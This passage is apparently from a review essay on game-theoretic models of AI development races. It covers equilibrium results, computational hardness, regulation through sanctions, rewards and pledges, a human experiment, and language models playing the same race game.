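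Treating time as continuous requires a more technical assumption. Suppose a firm plans to race except when its capability exactly equals the threshold, where it will pace. When it reaches the threshold, it might stay there, or it might pass straight through, because what it does at a single instant has no effect on where it ends up. Both paths fit the plan, so the plan alone doesn't determine what happens. Fudenberg and Koh specify which paths count and let each firm value a plan by the best of them.

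The assumption of exponential profits is probably the least worrying. Fudenberg and Koh prove a version of the pacing result for a much wider class of profit functions, provided the hazard never exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$. The assumption that safety research moves at a fixed speed looks harder to defend, since the firms in the race do much of that research themselves.

### Too many equilibria

Even a successful proof can leave the analyst with two opposite predictions, as in the middle region, and repeated games can leave many more. According to the *folk theorem*, if players are patient enough, almost any division of payoffs that the game can produce is the result of some equilibrium, provided every player gets more than the worst that its rivals could force on it.

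The RAND game shows how permissive this is. The chance $p$ that the race continues for another round has the same effect as patience. With a cost of 10, $p=0.9$ and equal interim earnings, permanent restraint is an equilibrium worth 60 to each country, and permanent acceleration is one worth 50. If Country 1 instead accelerates in the first round and every fifth round after that, Country 2 never accelerates, and any departure triggers permanent acceleration by both, Country 1 expects about 63.4 and Country 2 about 51.7.

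The lopsided arrangement is a bad deal for Country 2, but Country 2 never gains by breaking it. Even when cheating is most tempting, it is worth 52.4, compared with 52.5 for going along. The arrangement is therefore also an equilibrium, as are its mirror image and many others in between.

Fudenberg and Koh find something similar when they let firms' plans depend on the whole history of the race. This doesn't help firms to pace forever. A grim trigger supports permanent pacing only where pacing is worth at least as much as racing, which is again the lower cutoff. But if the discount rate and the hazard sum to less than $\alpha$, there are equilibria that both firms prefer to pacing. In these, each firm gets a turn at risky development, and the firm that goes second is willing to wait because it expects its turn later.

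A game can have several Nash equilibria, and the definition doesn't determine which one real players will reach. Requiring plans to depend only on the current state removes many candidates, but this is the analyst's choice, and real governments certainly hold grudges. Schelling argued that people who need to coordinate settle on whatever option stands out, which may depend on precedent, language or a public proposal. A complete pause, for instance, stands out more than a cap at 63% of full speed. His account seems right, but it is a claim about how people behave and can't be derived from the payoffs.

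Another approach is to prove something about all equilibria rather than pick one, as Fudenberg and Koh do in their second theorem. They show that when risk is low, every equilibrium, including those with plans that depend on history, is a permanent race if firms discount heavily enough. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, on the twenty-year reading, the discount rate and the hazard must add up to more than 25% a year. The 15% discount rate in the example is too low.

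They also put a ceiling on the probability of disaster by any given date. A firm can always race, which guarantees it the value of a level race. It can guarantee itself more by pausing when the firms are level, because its rival can then wait for safety research before moving on, and has reason to, since a disaster would end both firms' profits. Applying this reasoning repeatedly, from later moments back to earlier ones, raises the guaranteed amount towards a limit. If a path were so dangerous that the firms' combined profits fell below the sum of their guarantees, one of them would depart from it, so that path can't be an equilibrium.

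The ceiling holds whichever equilibrium the firms reach, which makes it more useful to a regulator than a prediction that depends on guessing the right equilibrium. It requires that firms start level at the threshold, that the discount rate exceed $\alpha$, and that safety research move at more than half of full speed. The worked example narrowly fails the last condition because its safety research moves at exactly half of full speed.

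### Finding even one equilibrium

John Nash proved that every game with a finite number of players and actions has at least one equilibrium, as long as players may use *mixed strategies*, in which they choose at random between actions with set probabilities. The proof gives no practical way to find an equilibrium.

Computer scientists later worked out how hard the search is. It is like a walk through a building with an enormous number of rooms joined by one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. The walk starts in a room with a way out and no way in. It must eventually reach a dead end, but it might pass through nearly every room first. Problems that can take this form, where a solution certainly exists and the difficulty is reaching it, make up a class called *PPAD*. A problem is *PPAD-complete* if it belongs to the class and a fast method for solving it would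 give a fast method for every other problem in the class.

*Strategies for quantum-enabled Bitcoin miners* (2026), a paper that applies game theory to cryptocurrency, reports that researchers showed in 2006 that finding a Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete. It adds that the standard exact algorithm for two players, by Lemke and Howson, can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the game, and that finding a second equilibrium when one is already known is NP-complete. Most experts think NP-complete problems have no fast general solution. This second task is often the one that matters for AI governance, because the racing equilibrium is easy to see and an adviser wants to know whether there is a better one.

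These results concern the worst case among all possible games. A laptop can solve most two-player games of moderate size, and zero-sum games, in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, are easy to solve at almost any size. AI races aren't zero-sum, because a catastrophe hurts both sides.

Modellers can also accept an approximate equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain more than some tolerance by changing alone. For two-player games with payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, *A Simple Algorithm Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (Li and Li, 2026) gives a fast method that guarantees a tolerance of about 0.31. Earlier researchers had long found it difficult to get below a third.

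A tolerance of 0.31 is too loose for the games in this field. In the RAND game with a cost of 10, payoffs run from 26 to 74, so 0.31 of the range is about 15 points. A player gains only 14 points by breaking mutual restraint. Mutual restraint would therefore count as an approximate equilibrium of a prisoner's dilemma, and the method could return it as an answer.

The smallest tolerance that fast methods are known to guarantee is 0.5 for three players, according to *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026). This tolerance approaches 1 as the number of players grows, and a tolerance of 1 allows any outcome. The paper shows that this growth in tolerance is probably unavoidable. Under a standard assumption about how hard PPAD problems are, for any tolerance below 1 there is some fixed number of players at which no fast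 method can guarantee it, even if a set share of the players may miss the target.

Deng and colleagues cite recent preprints in which OpenAI and Anthropic's Claude report algorithms for a standard logic problem that are fast enough to refute a related assumption, the exponential time hypothesis. They note that the reported speedup is too small to directly contradict the PPAD version.

I suspect most modellers would say this only partly explains why AI race models have two or three players. The size of the game is a more immediate obstacle. Two countries with two choices each need a table of four cells, but six firms with ten possible speeds each need a million, and twenty such labs need $10^{20}$. The number of plans grows even faster when plans can respond to events. If two countries each choose between two programmes in each of only three rounds, each country has about two million complete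 plans.

Proofs don't need tables, but they become difficult when there are many cases to consider. Fudenberg and Koh can describe any moment of their race with two quantities, the distance above safety and the gap between the firms. A third firm would add a second gap and put one firm in the middle, chasing one rival while another chases it.

Modellers who want more players usually make them identical and restrict what they can do. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* has three labs, though its formulas would also work for ten. Each lab chooses what share of its computing power to devote to capability research and keeps that share for the whole race, so no lab can respond to another. The paper's general result is that each lab has a stronger incentive to race when there are more labs, provided that the industry's total danger at a given research share doesn't depend on the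 number of labs. If each additional lab instead brings its own fixed danger, labs may each do less research as others join, but total risk still rises in the cases the paper calculates.

The size of the effects comes from fitted numbers. The paper assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, then calculates how sensitive the contest must be to speed for them to choose that share. If the critical period of the race lasts less than about 13 months, no level of sensitivity would lead them to choose it.

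### The same race under other rules

Several models from 2025 and 2026 describe roughly the same contest as Fudenberg and Koh. They differ on whether a worse catastrophe would make rational players more careful.

| Model | What the players choose | Does a worse catastrophe restrain them? |
|---|---|---|
| Fudenberg and Koh | Two firms adjust their speed at every moment | Yes |
| Root | The United States and China play a series of games, starting with a prisoner's dilemma | Only in the last game |
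| *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* | Two states decide when to deploy AGI, and the first to deploy ends the game | No |
| Roussel and colleagues | A leader and a laggard each race or pause, once | Yes, above a separate threshold for each |
| *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* | Two sides each build or pause, once | Yes, above a threshold |

Root starts with a prisoner's dilemma that ends in mutual sabotage and changes it one step at a time. He adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might deliver, then repeated play, then the possibility of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes competition fiercer. The two countries might cooperate to stop the technology from spreading only after he adds risks that accumulate and threaten everyone, such as misuse, misalignment or proliferation.

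Surprisingly, repetition is on the list of things that make matters worse, although it made restraint possible in the RAND game. A plausible reason is that repetition encourages restraint through the threat of future punishment, and a country that expects a breakthrough or a first strike to settle the contest has little to fear from retaliation afterwards. Root's change of verdict at the end assumes that misaligned AI endangers both sides, whereas wonder weapons threaten only the other side.

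#### The suicide region

A shared danger isn't enough, according to *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. In its model, whichever state deploys AGI first pays an investment cost $I$. With probability $\pi$ the system is safe and worth $V$, of which the other state receives a share $S$. Otherwise both states lose $D$, which here stands for the cost of ruin. The payoffs for leading and following are

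$$L=(1-S)\pi V-(1-\pi)D-I,\qquad F=S\pi V-(1-\pi)D.$$

The ruin term is the same whether a state leads or follows, so it cancels when the state compares the two. Suppose $I=10$, $S=0$, $\pi=0.5$ and $V=100$. If ruin costs 100, leading is worth −10 and following −50. If ruin costs 1,000, leading is worth −460 and following −500. Leading is better by 40 either way, so the state deploys.

A state in this model deploys as soon as $V$ exceeds 20, whatever ruin costs. Deploying is worth more than nothing only when $V$ exceeds 120 in the first case and 1,020 in the second. The suicide region is the range in between, and it grows as ruin gets worse. (The paper's proof of this subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order and gets a sign wrong, but the claim is correct.)

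A nuclear standoff differs from the AGI model because a country that holds its fire normally survives, so the damage from war is a reason not to strike. In the AGI model, the state that waits suffers the ruin anyway.

That follows because the model treats a state that waits as a follower, whose rival has already deployed. If neither state deploys, the payoff is zero, which is better than −10 or −50, but the model leaves this outcome out of the comparison. The paper defends this on the grounds that the RAND game describes the moment before a race starts, whereas its own game describes a race already under way. The same cancellation occurs in the RAND game, where the cost $c$ does not affect the choice of a country whose rival accelerates. The two models therefore give the same answer when a rival is certain to go ahead, but only the paper's model assumes that certainty.

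The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model also face a single shared disaster, and a higher hazard favours pacing. Only the frontier creates risk in their game, so a leader that slows down reduces the danger, at least until its rival catches up. In the suicide-region model, a state's restraint doesn't make anyone safer.

The paper goes on to let each state believe that its own safety work is better. The size of the ruin then matters again, but in the wrong direction. Believing that your system is safe with probability 0.6 and your rival's with 0.5 adds $0.1D$ to the value of getting there first, so the more a state fears disaster, the earlier it deploys. Both states can hold this belief, although at most one of them can be right. (The algebra also implies that a state that thought its rival was the safer developer would have a reason to hold back.)

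One way to close the region is to require a deposit that a state forfeits if it deploys without a safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the cost of ruin, which by the paper's own account nobody could pay. The other remedy is to share the prize. In the example where ruin costs 100, the loser would need a guaranteed share of about 45%.

#### When pausing is in a state's own interest

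Roussel and colleagues reach nearly the opposite conclusion with similar ingredients. They map the outcomes into four "worlds". In Safe Harmony both countries pause regardless. In Preemption both race. In Trust, pausing together and racing together are both equilibria. In Subversion, described earlier, a comfortable leader pauses and the laggard races. A country is willing to join a mutual pause when the cost of catastrophe, measured against a safe win worth 1, satisfies

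$$C>\frac{W}{1-s}\Big(1-e^{-(1-s)/\sigma}\Big)P_{\text{lose}}-1.$$

$W$ is how much better it is to win than to lose, $s$ is the probability that a winner who raced keeps control, and $P_{\text{lose}}$ is the country's chance of losing if both follow the same policy. $\sigma$ sets how much luck there is in the race. With $W=1$, $s=0.85$, $\sigma=0.1$ and even odds, the threshold is the 1.6 quoted in the last section. Either cutting $W$ to 0.7, so that the loser still gets something, or doubling $\sigma$ lowers the threshold to about 0.8.

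Roussel and colleagues stress that, unlike Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in 2016, they let a catastrophe be worse than losing the race. Their result requires this, but it depends just as much on the assumption that $1-s$ is both the risk that racing creates and the speed that racing gains. A country that takes only a small risk therefore gets only a small advantage.

With a racing risk of 1%, the threshold for $C$ is about 3.8, and it never exceeds 4 however small the risk becomes. If a 1% risk instead gave the same boost as before, raising an equal country's chance of beating a paused rival from 50% to 82%, the threshold would be about 38. Whether a moratorium is in a state's interest may therefore depend less on how bad a catastrophe would be than on how much speed a state can gain by taking a small risk, which this model fixes in advance.

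They also argue that governments increasingly see the cost as high, and cite open letters from researchers, opinion polls and the creation of national safety institutes since 2023. This is decent evidence of concern, but much weaker evidence that any government rates a catastrophe as at least 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. They acknowledge several other simplifications, including modelling a single round of play and treating each country as one decision-maker. An American government that faces an election every four years may not weigh long-term costs the way their formula does.

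#### Is it a prisoner's dilemma at all?

Grace (2026) argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast isn't clearly good for a developer "even selfishly". She acknowledges that the people involved are visibly racing and say so. But mutual racing is an equilibrium of both a prisoner's dilemma and a coordination game, so watching two sides race doesn't reveal which game they are in.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* turns this idea into the model described in the last section, where the alternative to building is a real pause. It disputes an argument by the commentator Hunter Ash. Ash argues that nuclear deterrence depends on countries being able to build weapons without firing them, whereas building a dangerous AI amounts to firing it. He concludes that an agreement could hold only if the probability of doom were well above 50%.

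The reply is a matter of arithmetic. Let winning be worth 10, losing −10 and doom −90, and let the probability of doom be 20% if anyone builds. The payoffs to one side are:

| | Rival pauses | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0 | −26 |
| Build | −10 | −18 |

Building is a mistake if the rival pauses, so mutual restraint is an equilibrium and the game is a stag hunt. At a 5% probability of doom, building alone would be worth 5 and the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. The formula in the last section puts the crossover between the two games at 10%. Ash's figure of 50% would be right only if the loss from doom were no larger than the gain from winning. According to the post, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the probability of doom at 10% or more.

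The best answer to this is the cancellation result from the suicide-region model. In the right-hand column of the table, where the rival is building, building is better by 8, and making doom worse lowers both payoffs equally. A government that expects its rival to go on building therefore gains nothing from learning that the game is a stag hunt. Since both sides are building, the burden of proof falls on whoever says they could stop.

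I think most game theorists would accept both arguments, since each is about a different column of the payoff matrix. The forum post is right that a treaty doesn't have to hold against a permanent temptation to cheat, and it concedes that the hard part is verification and assurance. The difficulty depends on the probability of doom. At 20%, pausing is the better bet if the rival is more than 44% likely to pause. At 12%, just past the crossover, the rival has to be more than 81% likely to pause. So near the crossover, a stag hunt is almost as unreassuring to a cautious government as a prisoner's dilemma.

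One reader, commenting under the post, also questions whose payoffs these are. An ageing leader, the reader points out, might see advanced AI as the difference between dying and living almost indefinitely, and so value winning far above anything in the table. If he valued winning as much as he feared doom, his crossover would be 50%, and mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if both sides are past their own crossover.

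## One race game studied with equations, people and language models

The models so far assume that governments and firms find their best responses, but real decision-makers may not. Researchers have studied close variants of one race game using equations, paid volunteers and language models, and the results offer some evidence of what decision-makers do instead.

The family begins with *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019), which used evolutionary game theory. In this method, players copy successful strategies, so they only need to notice who is doing better. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (Han, 2022) dates the method to 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price used it to analyse animal contests.

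### The race

Two teams race through $W$ development steps towards a prize $B$. In each round, each team works either safely or unsafely. Safe work costs $c$ and moves the team forward one step, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and moves it $s > 1$ steps. The teams also split ordinary revenue $b$ each round in proportion to their speed. A team that always works unsafely has a probability $p_r$ of a disaster that wipes out everything it has earned, and a team that does so half the time runs half that risk.

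Han and colleagues consider three strategies. A team can always be safe, always be unsafe, or play tit-for-tat, as in Axelrod's tournament, by starting safe and then copying what its rival did in the previous round.

Payoffs are averages per round. Take $c=1$, $b=4$, $s=1.5$, $B=10{,}000$ and $W=100$, which are among the values in the paper. Two safe teams earn 51 a round each, made up of 50 from half the prize and 1 from ordinary business. Two unsafe teams finish in two-thirds of the time, so half the prize is worth 75 a round to each, plus 2 from ordinary business, before allowing for disaster. If $p_r$ is 0.6, the payoffs to one team are:

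| $p_r=0.6$ | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 61.0 | 30.8 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, as in the RAND model when the cost of a reckless race is low.

### How copying settles the outcome

Imagine 100 teams, each of which plays against all the others and earns the average. From time to time a team compares its own payoff $f_A$ with another team's payoff $f_B$, and adopts the other's strategy with probability

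$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}.$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much payoffs affect whether a team copies a rival. With $\beta=0.1$, a team has a 73% chance of copying a rival that earns 10 more and a 50% chance of copying one that earns the same. Teams sometimes copy a rival that earns less.

Suppose that all 100 teams are safe and one switches to unsafe development as an experiment. It earns 61 against its safe rivals while the others earn about 51, so the others tend to copy it. A formula gives a probability of about 65% that its strategy spreads to the whole population (the *fixation probability*), compared with 1% if payoffs had no influence. A single safe team among 99 unsafe ones has practically no chance of spreading its strategy to all the others.

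If experiments are so rare that each new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, the population is nearly always uniform. The fixation probabilities determine how often it moves from one uniform state to another. Solving a small set of equations gives the *stationary distribution*, the share of time the population spends in each state. At $p_r=0.6$, it spends almost all its time unsafe.

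The result at $p_r=0.9$ is more interesting:

| $p_r=0.9$ | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 51 | 0.6 |
| Always unsafe | 15.2 | 7.7 |

All teams being safe and all teams being unsafe are now both Nash equilibria, but copying favours safety. A lone safe team converts an unsafe population about once in 6,600 attempts, while the chance that a lone unsafe team converts a safe population is below $10^{-60}$. In the long run, the population is therefore almost always safe. In large populations, copying generally favours the risk-dominant strategy, which is the one that does better against a rival equally likely to choose either.

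That long run may be very long, because an unsafe population has to go through thousands of failed experiments first. An AI race between a handful of companies could end well before then.

The main results in the original paper come from formulas and from solving the equations at many parameter values, so they need no random runs. However, the team's article for The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public, describes the model as a simulation that they ran hundreds of times. Han explains that simulation becomes useful when teams copy only their neighbours in a complicated network, where formulas are hard to find. In networks where a few teams have far more connections than the rest, the conflict between individual and shared interests shrinks considerably.

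### Short races, long races and regulation

In a short race the prize is so large that $b$ and $c$ hardly matter, and the thresholds become simple. Two safe teams do better than two unsafe ones when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{s}.$$

Copying favours safety only above a higher level. A safe team gets half the prize against a safe rival and nothing against an unsafe one. An unsafe team that escapes disaster gets the whole prize against a safe rival and half against an unsafe one, and it gets there sooner. Adding up each strategy's payoffs against both kinds of rival gives

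$$p_r>1-\frac{1}{3s}.$$

With $s=1.5$, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78, and they create three zones:

- Below 0.33, unsafe development spreads and the teams are better off for it. Han and colleagues call this the innovation zone.
- From 0.33 to 0.78, unsafe development spreads although all the teams would do better if everyone were safe. This is the dilemma zone.
- Above 0.78, safety spreads without any help. This is the compliance zone.

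A short race needs a rule against unsafe work only in the dilemma zone. The conditional strategy makes no difference here, because a team that is safe in the first round and then matches its unsafe rival never catches up. With five teams, the dilemma zone extends up to 0.94, because more competitors make it more likely that at least one will work unsafely.

In a very long race, the prize is distant and teams earn mostly ordinary revenue. Falling behind in one round matters little, so the conditional strategy can compete. With the same $b$ and $c$, and no chance of a regulator catching unsafe work, the conditional strategy prevails over constant unsafe development when $p_r$ is above 0.25. But two unsafe teams still earn more than two safe ones until $p_r$ reaches 0.5. When $p_r$ is between 0.25 and 0.5, copying makes the teams more careful than is good for their profits, and Han and colleagues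 recommend that policymakers encourage risk-taking.

That recommendation depends on a debatable payoff. Against an always-unsafe rival, the conditional team works unsafely in nearly every round, yet its payoff includes no risk of disaster. Later papers in the series explain that only a winning team can suffer the disaster. This is reasonable when the loss is mainly a forfeited prize, but much less reasonable when both teams have been selling unsafe products for thousands of rounds. If the conditional team bore the same risk as its rival, its threshold would rise to 0.5 and the gap would close. Han and colleagues find the same result when a disaster affects both teams.

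In their article for The Conversation, the researchers call short races "sprints" and long ones "marathons", and conclude that regulators should prioritise the races that will end soonest. This conclusion leaves out the formal model's zones. A sprint with a 10% risk of disaster is in the innovation zone, where the model implies that regulators should not restrict unsafe work.

That advice also warrants caution because it maximises only the average payoff of the racing teams and ignores harm to anyone else. Two unsafe teams share the same prize as two safe ones but get it a third sooner. Since payoffs are per round, saving that time is worth up to a 33% chance of losing everything. This makes sense only if a team can go straight into another equally valuable race. If a disaster's harm to outsiders were nine times the team's own loss, the boundary of the innovation zone would fall from 33%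 to about 3%.

*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) objects more broadly that existing models of this kind concentrate on winner-takes-all races and neglect the social setting. Companies might instead share safety benchmarks, or agree in advance to distribute extraordinary profits. In the short race, a smaller prize for coming first would give companies less reason to cut corners on safety.

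### Sanctions, rewards and pledges

A regulator who can't tell which zone a race is in may do harm by punishing unsafe work. *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) adds a strategy in which a company develops safely and slows down any rival that doesn't, though this also slows the company itself somewhat. It might do this by reporting misconduct to the authorities or refusing to collaborate.

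Punishment can help safety spread even when it slows the punisher as much as its target. If it stops both teams, neither reaches the prize, but the threshold for safety to spread falls from $1-1/(3s)$ to $1-1/s$ and the dilemma zone disappears. In the innovation zone, however, punishment that slows the target a lot and the punisher only a little lets safe teams defeat unsafe ones, even though the teams would have earned more by taking the risk. Han and colleagues call this over-regulation.

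Rewards avoid the problem. A rewarding team pays $s_\alpha$ of its own speed to give a safe partner an extra $s_\beta$, and it prevails against unsafe teams when

$$p_r>1-\frac{1+s_\beta-s_\alpha}{3s}.$$

If a boost of 3 costs 1.5, the threshold drops from 0.78 to 0.44. But ordinary safe teams accept rewards without giving any, so they displace the rewarding teams, and unsafe teams then displace them. The population keeps cycling through these three types of team, though it spends less time unsafe. Punishment is usually at least as effective in the dilemma zone, and rewards do better only when they are costly and bring a large return. Han and colleagues therefore suggest rewards when nobody knows how dangerous a technology is, and strong sanctions when the danger is clearly high, as with new aircraft.

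A regulator that lacks information can also let the teams reveal their intentions. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models teams that can pledge to work safely, with sanctions only for those that break a pledge. Committed teams work safely with one another but unsafely against any team that refuses to pledge. In the example with $p_r=0.6$, a team that openly refuses could earn 61 against a trusting safe rival, but only 30.8 against a committed team. Committed teams earn 51 from one another, less the cost of making the pledge, so refusing is no longer attractive.

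In the innovation zone, teams can decline the pledge and take risks without penalty. According to Han's overview, this arrangement greatly reduces unsafe work in the dilemma zone and avoids over-regulation elsewhere. But teams must be able to see who has signed and quickly catch anyone who cheats, which is the difficult part for AI companies.

### People in the race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the study. Each person ran an imaginary company against one competitor, and in every round both chose safe or unsafe development without knowing the other's choice. The round payoffs matched the $b$, $c$ and $s$ used above. Each company received 1 if both were safe and 2 if both were unsafe. If only one was unsafe, it received 2.4 and the safe company received 0.6.

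A race lasted at least five rounds. After the fifth round, and after each later one, it ended with probability 0.2, which gives an average of nine rounds. (The participants' instructions mistakenly gave the average as ten.) The player who had made more progress won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got 50 each. Winners and tied players, but not losers, then risked a setback that would cancel all their earnings from the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a cap of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the treatment.

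#### What theory predicted

Write $q$ for the cap, and suppose that players can only be always safe or always unsafe. Their expected payoffs are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 59 | 5.4 |
| Always unsafe | $121.6(1-q)$ | $68(1-q)$ |

Mutual safety is an equilibrium when 59 is at least $121.6(1-q)$, which requires a cap $q$ of about 0.515 or more. Mutual unsafe play is an equilibrium when $68(1-q)$ is at least 5.4, which requires a cap of about 0.921 or less. Mutual unsafe play is therefore the only equilibrium below 0.515, mutual safety is the only one above 0.921, and both are equilibria in between. The 10% treatment has only the unsafe equilibrium, and the other two treatments have both.

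These predictions change when players can respond to each other. Fernández Domingos and Han add the conditional strategy from the original model and a variant that starts unsafe and then copies the other player. With these strategies added, always playing safe is no longer an equilibrium at any of the three caps. A rival who is unsafe once and safe thereafter wins by half a step with almost no risk. Even at the 90% cap, that rival expects about 98 points, compared with 59 for a player who stays safe.

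At the 90% cap, constant unsafe play is not an equilibrium either. A player who starts safe and then copies an unsafe rival stays half a step behind, never wins, and so never faces the setback. That player expects 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe from the start. With all four strategies available, the predicted equilibrium is unsafe at caps of 10% and 60%. At 90%, the only predicted equilibrium is for both players to use the conditional strategy that starts safe, so neither ever plays unsafe.

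#### What they did

The participants showed no such switch. From the second round on, they chose unsafe development 64.0% of the time at the 10% cap, 55.8% at 60% and 56.4% at 90%. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that people would choose unsafe development less often at the 90% cap than at the 60% cap, but the data didn't support it. They had also expected people's general risk appetite, measured with a choice of gambles, to predict unsafe play, but it didn't.

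The researchers added the 10% treatment later, after the first results had differed from their model. Unsafe play was significantly more common in that treatment in a direct comparison, but the difference was not significant in regressions that controlled for factors such as nationality. About 69% of the participants in that treatment were South African, compared with 23% at the 60% cap.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis. When both players had just been safe, each step a player was behind raised that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a third. A one-step deficit is large in this game, equal to two extra unsafe choices by the rival. The effect was barely significant ($p=0.048$) and lost significance when the researchers left the player's first-round choice out of the regression. For a player who had just been unsafe against a safe rival, the estimated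 effect was small and in the opposite direction.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. In a simpler regression, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 2.4 times as high after the rival had been unsafe. In the preregistered analysis, which accounts for some pairs being generally less safe than others, the estimate fell by more than half and narrowly missed significance, as did the effect of trailing. It is hard to say how much people were reacting to the last move and how much some pairs had settled into a riskier race. These data make it plausible that falling behind drives unsafe development, but they don't establish it.

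Fernández Domingos and Han could still reproduce the overall pattern with an evolutionary model, provided that payoffs had very little influence. Chance accounts for much of the result in the best fit, where $\beta=0.01$ and 5% of players pick a strategy at random. At this $\beta$, a player copies someone earning 10 points more with a probability of only 52.5%.

The evolutionary prediction describes a population with long experience, whereas each participant played one race for a few pounds and never saw which strategies had done well elsewhere. This difference is a reasonable defence of the mathematics, but AI companies will not repeat their race thousands of times either, so the prediction may not describe their behaviour.

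### Language models in the race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, August 2026) tested seven language models on the same game, mostly smaller and cheaper versions of commercial systems. Each model played against a copy of itself. The study collected records for 60 players per model and compared their first five rounds with those of the 340 people.

#### Checking that a model follows the game

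A model can return a valid move without tracking the race, so Pham and colleagues first built a comprehension test. They ran it on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97.4% of questions about the rules and every question about the payoffs of a single round. Its accuracy was 37.0% when working out the current state of the race from what had happened, 22.2% when updating the state after a move, and 16.7% when calculating an expected payoff.

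The wording of the game also affected the model's choices. The researchers told the same race through eight stories, with the letters P and Q in place of "safe" and "unsafe". Six of the stories produced different play from a neutral version, by up to 34 percentage points, when P stood for safe, but none did when Q stood for safe. The model also did badly on the comprehension test for this version, so its play is weak evidence about strategy.

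Pham and colleagues did not run the test on the seven models in the main comparison. Larger models would probably score better, but without that check, an odd sequence of moves could be either a strategy or a sign of the model losing track of the game.

#### How the models played

Over the first five rounds, people were unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%. GPT-5.4 nano was close to the human figure at 54%, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73% to 83%.

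For five of the models, Pham and colleagues also give the rates at each risk cap. The table sets them beside the human rates from the second round on, and beside the evolutionary model when payoffs matter strongly:

| Share of unsafe choices | 10% cap | 60% cap | 90% cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model | 99.2% | 98.0% | 1.9% |
| People | 64.0% | 55.8% | 56.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100.0% | 80.1% | 69.9% |
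| Gemini 3 Flash | 100.0% | 72.3% | 53.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 83.8% | 70.8% | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 57.7% | 49.6% | 56.7% |
| GPT-5 nano | 12.3% | 15.1% | 14.5% |

None of the five shows the sharp drop between 60% and 90% that the evolutionary model predicts. The Gemini models gradually became safer as the cap rose, while GPT-5 nano barely changed.

Claude Opus 5 did switch sharply, but at a different point. It chose the unsafe option in essentially every decision at the 10% cap and almost never at the 90% cap, and its overall unsafe rate of 33% implies that it played safe at the 60% cap too. At each cap, this gave the pair the better of the two outcomes possible when both players make the same choice. Mutual unsafe play yields 61.2 at the 10% cap, slightly more than the 59 from mutual safety, but only 27.2 at the 60% cap. Opus 5 played against a copy of itself, so the study doesn't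 show how it would respond to a rival that exploited its restraint.

GPT-5.4 nano shows why a matching average is weak evidence. Its rates at the three caps are the closest to the human ones. However, when Pham and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict each population's choices, the rival's previous move accounted for 48% of the predictive weight for people and 7% for GPT-5.4 nano. Claude Sonnet 5, which was unsafe less than half as often as people were, came closest to them on this measure, at 51%. (These shares are rough guides, since even the human choices were hard to predict.)

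The human players' records were more varied than those of Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5 nano. A clustering algorithm sorted the players' records into eleven common patterns, leaving about 13% unassigned. The human players showed all eleven patterns. All of Claude Opus 5's records fell into two patterns, and 95% of GPT-5 nano's fell into three.

That comparison is slightly biased against the models. There were 340 people and only 60 records per model, so the human group had more chances to show rare patterns. The people were also different individuals, whereas each model's records came from a single system answering the same questions repeatedly. One person playing 60 races might look fairly uniform as well. The result is still a problem for using one model to represent a population.

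Pham and colleagues also ran races with three to five players. In the evolutionary model, the dilemma zone grows with the number of competitors. GPT-5 nano was unsafe 16.2% of the time with three players, 26.8% with four and 21.9% with five, while GPT-5.4 nano stayed between 83% and 87% unsafe. The payoffs and the length of the instructions changed with the number of players, so these results can't confirm or refute the theory.

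### Equilibrium against behaviour

In the four-strategy version, the equations' most definite prediction was that raising the cap from 60% to 90% would turn nearly universal unsafe play into nearly universal safe play, but the change had no detectable effect on people's behaviour.

Weaker versions of the theory do no better. With only the two constant strategies, both outcomes are equilibria at both caps, so the theory is consistent with almost any mixture of safe and unsafe pairs. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each player chooses a constant strategy at random and unsafe play is 32% under the 60% cap and 97% under the 90% cap. Unsafe play rises with the danger because a player is indifferent between the strategies only if the rival is likelier to be unsafe. Among people, unsafe play was about 56% in both treatments.

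The theory was more useful for understanding the structure of the problem. In the four-strategy analysis, unconditional safety was the strategy that a rival could most easily exploit, and conditional play was the behaviour to look for. The human data are at least consistent with conditional play. Policy advisers seem safer relying on this family of models for the direction of an effect and the reason for it than for a threshold such as 0.515. In this game, an adviser who expected behaviour to flip when a penalty crossed a calculated threshold would have been wrong.

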